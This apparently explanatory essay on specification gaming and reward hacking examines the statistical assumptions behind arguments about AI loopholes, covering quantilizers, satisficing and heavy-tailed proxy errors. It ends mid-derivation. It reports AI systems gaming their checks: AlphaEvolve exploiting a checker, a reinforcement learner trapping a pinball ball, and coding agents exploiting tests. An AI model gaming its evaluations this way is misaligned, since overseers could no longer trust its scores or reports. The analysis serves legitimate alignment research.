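# What arguments that AI systems will not seek loopholes assume about tails, independence and prior coverage

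## The loophole argument and three assumptions behind replies to it

In AI alignment, a loophole is a plan or output that scores highly on the measure guiding an AI system but fails by the standard its designers had in mind. Researchers also discuss loopholes under the names reward hacking, specification gaming and Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Some writers on AI safety argue that capable systems will naturally find loopholes, because searching for high scores is largely the same as searching for loopholes. Others reply that real systems do not search hard enough, or in the right places, for this to matter. Whether a reply succeeds depends on statistical facts about scores and errors, which its author may not state.

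The loophole argument does not require the system to intend mischief. In its 2025 background note on models that cheat on evaluations, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology likewise says that a solution spoils a measurement when it violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model understood.

### The argument

The best-known version of the loophole argument is in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Edge instantiation*, a wiki entry last edited in 2016. Its main example comes from Bill Hibbard, who suggested training AI systems to make humans smile, as a route to human happiness. Yudkowsky answered that the highest-scoring outcome would be a universe tiled with microscopic smiley faces. If the score counts smiling faces and ignores their size, making each face as small as possible produces the highest score. Yudkowsky credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the general point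 that maximizing some features of a solution tends to push the features left out of the score to extreme values.

Forbidding the bad solution does not help much. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, a companion entry, describes an AI that is meant to make humans happy and plans to give them heroin. When the programmers add a penalty for heroin, the AI turns to cocaine. When they penalize a list of drugs, it looks into inventing a new one, and later it considers paying humans to do the injecting. Each time, the search settles on the closest plan that the penalty misses. The entry predicts this behaviour only when similar plans also satisfy the criterion the system searches by, the domain is too rich for anyone to list all the relevant neighbouring plans, and nobody has written down exactly what is valuable in it. Noughts and crosses does not meet these conditions, since a programmer can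 check every square.

Stripped of its examples, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. For some plans, the score exceeds the real worth of the plan.
2. The system compares many plans and favours the ones with higher scores.
3. Among the plans it compares, the very highest scores come mostly from overestimates, and these fall on plans that are bad.
4. Therefore the plan it chooses will tend to be a loophole.

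Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. The third carries most of the weight, and it is a claim about quantities.

### The optimizer's curse

Part of the third premise follows from selection alone. Suppose ten builders would each spend about the same amount to build a school, and each estimates that cost with some honest error. The town hires the lowest bidder, who is probably the builder who underestimated most. The town should therefore expect the school to cost more than the bid, even though nobody cheated.

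Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, proved a general result for decision analysis. If someone takes unbiased estimates at face value and picks the option with the highest one, that option will on average turn out worse than its estimate. The wiki entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces their example, in which three options are all worth zero and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate is then 0.85 too high on average.

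This is weaker than the loophole argument. The person choosing among those three options is disappointed but no worse off, since the other two were also worth zero. Getting from disappointment to a bad plan requires a further assumption about where the errors occur.

Errors in AI work can fall in particular places. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses a language model to write and revise programs, scores the results with a checking program, and builds on the best ones. The mathematician Terence Tao, who used it with colleagues on open problems, reported in a November 2025 post that it was extremely good at finding exploits in their checking code. In *math discovery at scale*, Tao describes asking for polygons in which every vertex has four other vertices at the same distance from it. The first checker accepted distances that were only approximately equal, so AlphaEvolve put many of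 the points in almost the same place. The researchers' paper, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), calls this a "cheating phenomenon" and concludes that the choice of checker strongly affects the quality of the results.

The same AlphaEvolve search also slightly improved on the best known solution for 23 of 67 problems and matched it on 36 more, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). So a strong search that optimizes an imperfect score can produce both exploits and real discoveries in one project.

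### Tails: how often the score is extremely wrong

A plan has a true value V and a proxy score U, which is the number the system is selected or trained to raise. The two differ by an error X, so U = V + X. A loophole is a plan with a high U and a low V.

Best-of-n is a simple model of search. The system draws n plans from its base distribution (the probabilities with which it produces plans before any selection by score) and keeps the one with the highest U. Developers use this method with language models. The agent in Yudkowsky's examples is an argmax maximizer, which scores every possible plan and carries out the top one.

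Suppose V and X are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. V and X are then interchangeable, so on average half of any score is true value. The best of 1,000 plans scores about 4.6, of which 2.3 is true value. The best of 1,000,000 scores about 6.9, of which 3.4 is true value. The optimizer's curse is severe here, since the score is on average twice the plan's true value, but more search still finds better plans.

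Now suppose V stays the same but X has a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. This distribution is also bell-shaped, but its tails shrink as a power of the distance from the centre. An error above 10 has a probability of about one in 1,000, compared with less than one in 10²³ for a normal error.

| | Best of 1,000 | Best of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal error: average winning score | 4.6 | 6.9 |
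| Normal error: average true value | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| t error: average winning score | 14 | 140 |
| t error: average true value | 0.35 | 0.035 |

With the t error, a thousandfold increase in search multiplies the score by ten and divides the true value by ten. Far from the centre, the density of X falls as the fourth power of distance, so, given a high score u, the probability of a true value v is proportional to the normal density of v times (u − v)⁻⁴. For large u, the last factor is approximately a constant times e^(4v/u), which shifts the bell curve for V to the right by 4/u. This shift shrinks as the score rises, so a higher score gives less information about V. Some of the gap with the normal case comes from the t distribution's larger variance, 3 against 1, but rescaling the errors to a variance of 1 only changes the true values to roughly 0.7 and 0.06.

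A little search helps even here. The expected true value rises to about 0.9 at around twenty draws, then declines. This fits the definition in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), which requires a threshold past which further selection lowers the true reward while the proxy reward keeps rising. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) observed such a turning point in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*. They had a language model answer GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and selected answers with an open reward model. Accuracy rose above the base model's, then fell as they sampled more answers per problem. This pattern does not prove that the errors had heavy tails, because dependence between error and quality can also produce it.

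A tail assumption, then, is a claim about how quickly very large errors become rare. Light tails fall off at least exponentially and heavy tails more slowly. If an author relies on light tails and the errors have heavy ones, extra search goes into finding error. What matters is the comparison with the tail of V. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that when both follow power laws and true value has the thicker tail, the proxy remains an excellent guide at the top. When the error has the thicker tail, the correlation among top scorers turns negative. (*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) carries the heavy-tail analysis over to the penalties used in training.)

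It is hard to tell from ordinary performance which case applies. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors, a proxy that has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal justifies selecting the top 49% of candidates, but no smaller share. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

The word "tail" can also mislead. In *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026), it refers to the proxy score, which is confined between 0 and 1, and a heavy tail means that many responses score near the maximum. The paper likewise concludes that best-of-n suits light tails and that heavy tails call for caution, but applying that result to X would require further argument.

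### Independence: whether the errors have anything to do with quality

The independence assumption is that the size of the error, X, is unrelated to the true value, V. Under this assumption, a better plan always has at least as good a chance of winning as a worse one, so best-of-n cannot on average do worse than a single random draw. That is why the last figure in the table is close to zero and not below it. When errors are heavy-tailed but independent of the true value, the search achieves little, but it does no harm on average.

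When error depends on true value, selecting plans by score can do harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has zero mean and the same variance at every level of true value, so the usual checks for bias would find nothing. The only difference is that worse plans have slightly thicker error tails. As selection tightens, the expected true value goes to minus infinity, because the most extreme scores come increasingly from the worst plans, which have the thickest tails.

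Dependence between value and error is not always dangerous. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) shows that when the two are jointly normal and correlated, and value varies more than error, more selection still raises the true value without limit, only at a different rate. In the paper's other case, large errors tend to accompany low true values, and the expected true value falls to its minimum as the proxy rises. It falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. For one setting of the tail, doubling the score threshold cuts the expected value to a quarter, and for a lighter tail, to a sixteenth. Advice to keep the errors light-tailed is sound under independence but would backfire in this example.

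Independence is a natural assumption for a noisy thermometer but an odd one for loopholes. In Tao's polygon problem, crowding the points together got the answer past the checker and also made it worthless. The smiley faces score well because they are tiny, which is also what is wrong with them. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a recommendation algorithm whose designers underestimate how habit-forming its content is. Over 100,000 candidate settings, the designers' measure correlated with the real goal at 0.8. The setting with the best measured score, 61,099, achieved 986 on the real goal, while another setting reached 56,539. The simulation is a toy, as they acknowledge, but its error comes from a mistaken model of the user, with no random noise.

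### Prior coverage: which plans come up at all

A system cannot select a loophole that is not among the plans it evaluates. The prior coverage assumption concerns how much probability the base distribution gives to loopholes and to good plans that score highly.

Suppose a loophole outscores every honest plan and has a prior probability of one in a million. It has about a 0.1% chance of turning up in 1,000 draws and about a 63% chance in 1,000,000, and the system chooses it whenever it turns up. Someone who tested the system at 1,000 draws would see it behave well in 999 runs out of 1,000 and could easily credit its good character, when the real reason was the small number of draws. The relevant probability is also the combined probability of all loopholes. If there are a thousand different loopholes at one in a million each, the chance of finding at least one in 1,000 draws rises to about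 63%, which is why blocking them one at a time, as in the heroin story, gains so little.

Many systems also do not draw from a fixed distribution. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), another mathematical project with AlphaEvolve, describes how the system keeps a memory of high-scoring programs and proposes edits to them. Once half of an exploit has raised a program's score, finding the other half is no longer a one-in-a-million event, so an estimate of coverage for the first round can be badly wrong by the hundredth.

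Coverage of good plans matters just as much. Huang and colleagues measure it by dividing the probability that a better policy gives a response by the probability that the base model gives it, then averaging this ratio over the better policy's responses. If the ideal answer is a single response that the base model produces once in a million draws, this coverage coefficient is one million. They prove that for any selection method there are cases where the loss is at least a quarter of the square root of the coefficient times the reward model's root-mean-square error. In this example, an error of only 0.001 gives a loss of at least 0.25, on a scale where the best possible response may score no more than 1. The reward model can be accurate on nearly everything the base model writes and still be badly wrong about the rare response that matters. An argument that relies on the base distribution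 to exclude loopholes therefore also has to explain why that distribution would cover good plans.

### Rebuilding an argument fairly

Few of the published replies number their premises, so anyone reconstructing them can easily add an assumption the argument doesn't need. Here, a premise counts as stated if the author asserts it, and as argued for if the author also gives reasons or evidence. It counts as unstated only if the conclusion can fail without it and it appears nowhere in the text, the footnotes or the author's replies to critics.

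In *Edge instantiation*, Yudkowsky states two assumptions outright: that a capable system does not automatically pursue what people meant, and that no short formula captures human values. The entry also argues that advanced agents search a larger space of solutions than people do, which bears on coverage, and it uses Russell's point about neglected features to argue against independence. It does not say how rare large errors are, but this hardly matters to the argument, because an agent that takes the maximum over all plans will find the largest score however rare it is. Most of the replies replace that agent with a weaker one, and rarity then becomes important.

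Someone who says that loopholes will not be a problem may be predicting which systems people will build. In the comments under *Nearest unblocked strategy*, a reader whom the reply addresses as Paul explains that "I don't expect X to be a problem" can mean this. Paul expects any design that suffers from the problem to be unworkable for many other reasons too, and so expects sensible people to build something else. Showing that a maximizer with a patched goal would find loopholes does not refute this prediction, because Paul had already granted that it would.

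Six arguments follow. The first three rely on quantilizers, which pick at random from the top fraction of a base distribution; satisficing, which means stopping at a good-enough plan; and penalties that keep a model near its pretrained behaviour. The fourth is Alex Turner's argument that agents with values are not argmax maximizers, the fifth is Beren Millidge's that trained networks mostly repeat solutions they have learned, and the sixth is that networks learn human concepts well enough. The evidence against them comes from coding agents, which exploit their tests even though they are not perfect maximizers of anything.

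## Quantilizers: a proposal that states its assumptions

Of the published replies to the loophole argument, Jessica Taylor's is the most explicit about its assumptions. Taylor, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, set it out in the 2015 paper *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*. The paper proposes a way to build a system that uses a flawed score, and it proves a limit on the harm the flaws can do, but it does not predict that AI systems will leave loopholes alone. Its abstract, reproduced in MIRI's *New paper*, gives the example of a maximizer that tries to make money on the stock market with no regard for whether it causes a crash.

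### The algorithm and the cost bound

A quantilizer takes a score, a base distribution over actions and a fraction q. It ranks the actions by score and keeps the top-scoring ones that together make up a fraction q of the base distribution's probability. It then picks one of these at random, with the same relative odds as in the base distribution. At q = 1 it samples from the whole base distribution. As q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer, but only over actions that the base distribution could have produced.

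Write P(a) for the base probability of an action a, and Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer gives it. The surviving actions have a total probability of q under P, so the quantilizer divides each of their probabilities by q to make them add up to 1. All other actions get zero. (An action on the boundary gets whatever is left over, which is at most its full share.) For every action, then,

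Q(a) ≤ P(a) / q.

Suppose each action also has a cost c(a), zero or more, that the score leaves out. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

average cost under Q ≤ (average cost under P) / q.

A 10% quantilizer therefore costs at most ten times as much, on average, as the base distribution, and a 1% quantilizer at most 100 times as much. The cost here is the amount by which the proxy score overstates the true value, so the argument runs:

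1. Over the base distribution, the score overstates the true value by at most k on average, counting any plan it understates as zero.
2. The system picks at random from the top fraction q of that distribution.
3. Therefore the score of its choice overstates the true value by at most k/q on average.

This limit doesn't require light tails or independence. The overestimates can be spread across many plans or concentrated in one plan in a billion, and they can fall on exactly the plans with the highest scores. Even an adversary who knew the algorithm and placed the costs to do the most damage could not exceed the limit. Heavy tails matter only if they make the average large or infinite. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's example of unlimited harm from increasingly tight selection is consistent with the limit, because k/q also grows without bound as q shrinks.

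Best-of-n has the same protection. The winner's cost cannot exceed the total cost of all n candidates, which is on average n times the base average. Best-of-1,000 thus has the same bound as a 0.1% quantilizer, but a slightly lower score. If scores are normally distributed, its winner averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, against 3.37 for the quantilizer. Taylor proved that no strategy can score higher than a quantilizer while keeping this limit for every possible cost. If a strategy made some action more than 1/q times as likely as before, an adversary could put the whole cost on that action and break the limit. Each action's probability is therefore capped at 1/q times its original value, and the way to score highest under this cap is to give the best-scoring actions as much probability as it allows, which is what a quantilizer does.

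None of this makes the chosen plans good. If the errors are t-distributed, as in the earlier example, shrinking q eventually brings the plans' average true value back towards that of a random draw.

### A rare disaster at two settings

Suppose a firm wants plans for saving money, and the base distribution imitates its staff. The estimated savings from these plans are normally distributed with a mean of $1,000 and a standard deviation of $1,500. One plan in ten million has the highest estimate but causes a $100 million loss that the estimate ignores, so the average hidden cost of a staff plan is $10.

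| | Chance of disaster | Average estimated saving | Average hidden cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating staff | 1 in 10,000,000 | $1,000 | $10 | $990 |
| q = 1% | 1 in 100,000 | $5,000 | $1,000 | $4,000 |
| q = 0.01% | 1 in 1,000 | $6,900 | $100,000 | −$93,100 |

The disaster survives every cut because it has the highest score, so these hidden costs equal the limit exactly. A maximizer would choose the disaster every time. Lowering q from 1% to 0.01% raises the estimated saving by 38% and the hidden cost a hundredfold, and the net result turns negative at around q = 0.17%. The estimates alone would show steady improvement. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant make this criticism in *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of agents. They describe the setting as a knob that seems to improve performance, while raising the risk, until a possibly sudden failure.

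The firm also has to know how common the disaster is. If one plan in a million led to disaster, the 1% quantilizer would lose $5,000 on average instead of gaining $4,000. To establish with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in ten million, the firm would need to observe about 30 million staff plans without a disaster.

### Where the base distribution comes from

MIRI suggests weighting actions by how likely a human is to perform them. An AI system tasked with curing cancer might find that it can lower cancer rates by spreading another terminal illness. People hardly ever do such things, so a quantilizer would rarely do them either, however well they scored. *Embedded Agency* asks in reply where a trusted distribution would come from, and how anyone would estimate its expected error. The 30 million plans above illustrate the difficulty.

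Human behaviour can also change once a score matters. In the comments under *When to use quantilization*, a 2019 post by the researcher Ryan Carey, one reader compares quantilizing to hiring a teacher at random from those above some performance threshold. This approach works if the pool contains a fixed, limited amount of "counterfeit performance". But if all the teachers exploit the metric as much as they can, there may be no limit to the counterfeit performance, and the base distribution is already full of loopholes before selection.

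Another option is to use the agent's surroundings as the base distribution. Tom Everitt and colleagues analyse this in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). Their agent explores a set of states, some of which have false reported rewards, then picks one at random from those whose reported reward exceeds a threshold and stays there. For 100 states with rewards between 0 and 1, at most one of them corrupt, their theorem sets the threshold at 0.9 and assumes that at least ten states pass it. The agent then has at least a 90% chance of landing on an uncorrupted state worth 0.9 or more, so its average true reward is at least 0.81. In a small gridworld test, quantilising agents obtained similar reported reward to a standard learning algorithm but much more true reward.

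The proof depends on both the number of passing states, ten, and the number of corrupt states, one. If the corrupt state were the only one above 0.9, the agent would choose it every time.

A quantilizer might also replace itself with a different kind of agent, just as a satisficer could reach its "good enough" threshold by building a maximizer. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will avoid such delegation if delegating would be bizarre under its base distribution. *Embedded Agency* objects that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its own algorithm when it improves itself or builds new agents. The bound covers building a maximizer like any other action, but that action's base probability may not be low. Programmers often write optimizers, so imitating programmers would give little protection.

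### Hidden benefits and unlimited losses

Plans can have unforeseen benefits as well as costs. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out how this affects the guarantee. There, true performance is the score plus a hidden part that can be positive or negative. The designer knows only that the hidden part averages at least −k over human demonstrations.

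If the hidden part can never exceed some ceiling c, a quantilizer still has the best guarantee, but its average performance may fall short of its score by as much as k/q + c(1 − q)/q. In the savings example, if the estimate can miss up to $100 of a plan's benefit, the limit on the average shortfall at q = 1% rises from $1,000 to $10,900, which is more than the plans save. This is because, in the average over all plans, small hidden benefits on ordinary plans can offset a much greater risk of disaster, and selection may then discard most of the ordinary plans and keep the disastrous ones.

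If hidden benefits and hidden losses are both unbounded, every strategy other than exact imitation can do arbitrarily badly. If hidden losses are bounded but hidden benefits are not, either plain maximizing or plain imitation gives the best guarantee, and quantilizing does no better.

The original bound still holds if, as in the first premise above, k limits the overestimates alone, with nothing subtracted for plans that turn out better than their scores. But someone who observes only how well demonstrations turn out overall learns the net figure, so the weaker results apply.

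MIRI acknowledges a related problem, that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value. *When to use quantilization* concludes that a fully general, autonomous task is best modelled with no limit in either direction, because even demonstrated actions could have far-reaching effects. According to the post, quantilization is more promising for tasks where doing somewhat better than a human is enough, where people have put everything important into either the score or the demonstrations, and where the system does not make rare, enormous benefits even rarer. Carey thought it was still unclear whether any important task meets these conditions.

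### Choosing the fraction

Even with a fixed score and a trustworthy base distribution, the wrong q can lead to bad choices. Suppose 0.1% of plans are loopholes with scores above 90, 2% are good plans with scores between 80 and 90, and the rest are mediocre. At q = 20%, about nine choices in ten are mediocre. At q = 2%, 95% of choices are good and 5% are loopholes. At q = 0.1%, every choice is a loophole. If there were no good plans, no value of q would work, because only loopholes would score highly.

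Someone might instead choose at random among plans that score close to the maximum. This avoids most plans, which are mediocre, but is more likely to pick one that exploits a loophole. It would work best on a task with a capped score and many ordinary ways to reach the cap, such as making a single paperclip with the right tools at hand.

### Many decisions in a row

MIRI also reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Suppose an agent makes ten decisions and applies a 10% quantilizer to each. No single action becomes more than ten times as likely as before, but a particular sequence of ten actions can become ten billion times as likely. The average total cost still rises at most tenfold if it is the sum of a separate cost for each decision, but this limit no longer holds if the cost depends on the combination of actions. For example, an agent that writes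 a program line by line, choosing each line from those that programmers commonly write, can produce a program that no programmer would have written.

Quantilizing the whole sequence restores the limit. But then the ten decisions share a single factor of ten, about 1.26 each, and the agent performs little better than one that only imitates. For long tasks, a designer has to accept a weak guarantee, accept a weak agent, or justify the assumption that the harm from each decision adds up separately.

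### The comparison with a restricted output

Another objection is that a quantilizer amounts to a perfect optimizer with a very short output. Naming one plan from a list of 100 takes about 6.6 bits, and naming one from a list of 10,000 takes about 13.3. A list of roughly 1/q random plans will usually contain one from the top fraction q, so an optimizer limited to slightly more than log₂(1/q) bits of output can match the quantilizer's score. Conversely, if plans are random strings in a rich enough code, any plan that can be described in n bits has a probability of at least about 2⁻ⁿ, so a quantilizer with q slightly below 2⁻ⁿ will score at least as well as an optimizer limited to n bits. AI safety researchers have long doubted that restricting a superintelligent system's output would make it safe, and if this objection is right, they should doubt quantilizers for the same reason.

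The equivalence concerns scores rather than expected cost, which is what the bound limits. The second half of the objection also assumes a particular base distribution. A short program that takes over a computer network may be fairly probable among random strings but extremely improbable among the actions of office staff. If the base is random strings, the expected cost may be large from the start, in which case Taylor's premise fails. If the base is safe, the first half is reassuring, because an optimizer that picks the best of 100 plans drawn at random from it has an expected cost of at most 100 times the base average. The objection does refute the view that a moderate q makes a system safe whatever it samples from.

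### Carey's experiments

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated games, each with a proxy score that differed from the real aim. The real aims were to reach a finish line quickly, to make a one-legged robot travel forward, and to score well at pinball without trapping the ball between two bumpers.

| Game | Human demonstrations | Proxy score | What a reinforcement learner did |
|---|---|---|---|
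| Mountain Car | 901 | Position to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill, short of the finish |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Trapped the ball, which bounced indefinitely |

To build each quantilizer, Carey ranked the demonstrations by proxy score and trained a neural network to imitate the top fraction q. Values of q ranged from 0.5 down to 0.01, with five runs at each setting. Carey compared the quantilizers with an imitator of all the demonstrations and with the reinforcement learner in the table, which was trained on the proxy.

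The quantilizers achieved more of the real aim than the reinforcement learner in all three games, but they beat plain imitation only in Hopper. There, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 was substantially better than the imitator, while larger values of q made little difference. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers were somewhat worse than the imitator. The theory would have suggested a different order, since Video Pinball is the only one of the three games where the hidden part of the reward has a ceiling and the guarantee applies.

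These results modestly support quantilizers. Imitation alone avoided the exploits, so beating the reinforcement learner does not show that quantilizing adds anything. The poor results in Video Pinball do not count against the theorem either, because it applies to exact sampling from the base distribution. A 1% cut of 380 demonstrations leaves about four to learn from, and reducing q did not clearly raise the proxy score in that game.

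### Later work on limited selection

A designer can implement a quantilizer by sampling if q is not too small. For a q of 1%, the designer could draw 10,000 plans, keep the best 100 and pick one of those at random. Sampling becomes impractical for a q of one in a billion, and training a system to do the equivalent by itself is harder. A proponent of risk-averse AI systems called this an open problem in a comment exchange on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation. The wiki entry *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

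Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects the method. It argues that quantilizers, like satisficers, restrict all of an agent's planning and execution, so the loss of performance would be too great for the safety gained. In the savings example, estimated savings fall from $6,900 to $5,000, a loss that looks small beside the hidden cost. The loss would be far larger on a task where the best plans are ones people almost never think of.

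Recent papers on language models study related methods. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* considers methods that use a proxy reward to select outputs from a reference model, with adjustable strength. It proves that as selection gets stronger, the true reward can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The paper uses this result to tune the strength of selection, much like choosing q, and introduces Best-of-Poisson, a variant of best-of-n with a random number of draws. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) keeps best-of-n but lowers the scores of responses about which the reward model is uncertain. It proves an advantage over ordinary best-of-n in a simplified model, which the paper says is not meant to represent language or reward modelling realistically. A quantilizer does not need to identify suspicious plans in this way, because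 its bound holds wherever the errors are.

### The three assumptions in Taylor's argument

| Assumption | Status |
|---|---|
| Tails | Light tails not needed. The argument states that the average overestimate under the base distribution must be small. |
| Independence | Not needed. The bound allows the errors to fall on the worst or highest-scoring plans. |
| Prior coverage of loopholes | Stated, as the small expected cost of the base distribution. Human actions are the suggested source, and ordinary actions with extreme consequences remain an acknowledged problem. |
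| Prior coverage of good plans | Not needed for the bound, but needed for the system to be useful. Carey states it in the 2019 post, as the condition that performance somewhat better than a human's is enough. |

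## Satisficing: stopping at a plan that is good enough

A satisficer accepts any plan that reaches a fixed score, whereas a quantilizer chooses from a fixed share of plans, whatever their scores. The term "satisficing" comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who was describing how organisms cope when they cannot find the best option. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) quotes a passage in which Simon looks for a way of choosing that would "permit satisfaction at some specified level of all of its needs". In the standard version, which *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) sets out, the agent explores until it finds an option above its aspiration level, then keeps choosing that option.

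Simon used satisficing to explain how creatures with limited abilities get by. Writers on AI safety recommend it for a different reason, to keep capable systems away from extremes. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) responds to researchers who hope that maximizing a single reward will produce general intelligence. It compares one of their scenarios to the paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips, and says this danger is why people who work on AI safety have recommended "satisficing rather than unbounded maximisation". Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) acknowledges the appeal of satisficing before arguing against it, noting that only a maximizer will "attempt to squeeze the universe to every drop of utility that it can".

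As an argument about loopholes, this becomes:

1. The worst loopholes have extreme scores, and only a search for the highest score reliably finds them.
2. A satisficer stops at any plan that scores at least t.
3. So it has no need to search among the extremes.
4. Therefore the plan it accepts will probably be an honest one.

The last step does not follow, because a threshold rules out the plans below it but does not determine which of the plans above it the system will choose. Many loopholes also have ordinary scores. If a program has to pass 50 tests, one that has stored the 50 expected answers passes as many as one that works.

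### Ten thousand acceptable plans

Suppose 10,000 plans are good enough, of which 1,000 are honest and 9,000 are loopholes. A satisficer that picks one of them uniformly at random has a 90% chance of choosing a loophole. If it instead draws plans from a base distribution and takes the first that is good enough, that chance depends on how likely the distribution is to produce each plan.

| Probability of each honest plan, relative to each loophole | Chance of choosing a loophole |
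|---|---|
| One tenth | 98.9% |
| Equal | 90% |
| 81 times | 10% |
| 1,000 times | 0.9% |

The plans, the scores and the threshold are the same in every row. Raising the threshold can also change the result. If a higher threshold leaves 10 honest plans and 900 loopholes, a system that is 81 times as likely to choose any given honest plan as any given loophole will choose a loophole 53% of the time, up from 10% at the lower threshold.

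*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) models a satisficer as picking uniformly at random among all outcomes worth at least t. In one example, three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and the threshold is 3, so two of them always qualify. Averaged over the six possible orderings, the satisficer ends up in a given pair of outcomes two-thirds of the time and in the remaining one a third of the time. The paper proves that satisficers, like maximizers, tend to favour the larger set of outcomes. A uniform satisficer's behaviour therefore depends heavily on whether there are more ways to cheat than to do the job properly.

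A satisficer that draws from a base distribution has more protection. If a share s of the distribution meets the threshold, the system behaves like a quantilizer with q = s, and the quantilizer's limit on the average overestimate applies. But a quantilizer's designer chooses q, while s depends on how hard the task is. If only one plan in a million meets the threshold, the average overestimate can be a million times what it is under the base distribution, and the designer may never find out.

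### A threshold for language models

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies Simon's idea to language models, arguing that once a response scores high enough, raising its score further "might not be necessary to satisfy human preferences". To test this, the researchers sampled 20 responses per prompt from a small open model, Zephyr-7B, and scored them for harmlessness with a reward model, which gave scores from −36 to 0. GPT-4 then judged the responses and rated over 90% of those scoring −12 or higher as harmless.

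The fourth step needs this kind of evidence because it measures what lies above the bar, but the evidence covers only responses that the model produces without steering. The paper's proposed method, SITAlign, steers the model towards one goal, such as helpfulness, while requiring a minimum expected score on another, such as harmlessness. Steering changes how often each response comes up, so the 90% figure may no longer hold. And because the minimum applies to the expected score, an even mixture of responses scoring 0 and −24 would meet a minimum of −12.

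On a set of safety-related prompts, SITAlign beat a leading rival by 22.3% in helpfulness, as judged by GPT-4, while meeting its harmlessness target. But *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* leaves the question of whether satisficing reduces the over-optimization of reward models to future research.

### What happens as the bar rises

*Catastrophic Goodhart*, by Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, is mostly about KL penalties, but its Theorems 5 and 6 use a simpler model of selection. The model keeps only plans whose proxy score U is at least t, and the theorems describe how the average true value V of those plans behaves as t rises. According to a footnote, this could describe a satisficer that takes random acceptable actions.

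Theorem 5 covers heavy-tailed errors. It assumes that:

- the error X is independent of V, and V has a finite mean;
- X is subexponential, which means that the chance of two independent errors adding up to more than x approaches twice the chance of a single error exceeding x, so that a huge total nearly always comes from one huge error;
- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X, in the sense that for some p > 1, the ratio of P(V > t) to P(X > t) goes to zero even after multiplication by tᵖ.

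Under these conditions, if a satisficer sets a very high threshold, the average true value of the plans it accepts falls back to the average over all plans, so it does no better than if it accepted any plan.

The proof divides the values of V into four ranges, using a boundary h that grows slowly with t. If V is below −h, the error X has to exceed t + h for the plan to pass, which is too rare to matter. If V is between h and t − h, then V and X both have to be fairly large, which is less likely than a single huge error. If V is above t − h, the plan can pass with little or no help from the error, but V's tail is too light for this to happen often. The remaining plans, with V between −h and h, need an error of about t. The tail of X is so flat at that distance that a slightly better plan is hardly more likely to pass than a slightly worse one. The selected plans therefore have much the same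 spread of true values as the plans had before selection.

Theorem 6 covers errors with very light tails. It again assumes independence, along with a true value that has a finite mean and no upper limit. The error must satisfy P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) → 0, which means that when t is large, an error above t almost never exceeds t + 1. A plan that is one unit better needs one unit less error to pass, and at high thresholds this advantage outweighs the rarity of better plans. The average true value of the plans that pass therefore grows without limit as the threshold rises.

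Ordinary light tails are not enough for this result. With an exponential error, each further unit is less likely by the same constant factor, so neither theorem applies. If V is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average true value above a threshold works out as the density of scores at t divided by the share of scores above t. This gives:

| Error | Average V when t = 3 | Average V when t = 30 | As t grows |
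|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 1.75 | 15 | Rises without limit |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 0.98 | 1.00 | Levels off at 1 |
| Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0.90 | 0.10 | Falls to 0 |

The last row is the best statistical case for satisficing. A modest threshold secures an improvement that a high threshold loses, as with best-of-n under the same errors, but the designer cannot tell from the scores alone how high the threshold can go before the improvement is lost.

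### When the error depends on the true value

*Catastrophic Goodhart* acknowledges that independence "seems to be violated in practice". Its footnote 6 tests a weaker condition, in which the errors have light tails and average zero at every level of true value, but their spread varies with that value. In the example, the true value V is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise.

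According to the footnote, the average true value goes to 0 as the threshold rises. A direct calculation gives 1 instead. A plan outside the noisy band passes only if V itself is at least t, and the chance of this shrinks roughly as e^(−t²/2). A plan inside the band with true value v can pass with the help of an error of t − v, and the chance of that shrinks roughly as e^(−(t − v)²/8), which is far more slowly. So at high thresholds almost every acceptable plan comes from the band. Expanding the square gives

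(t − v)² = t² − 2tv + v²,

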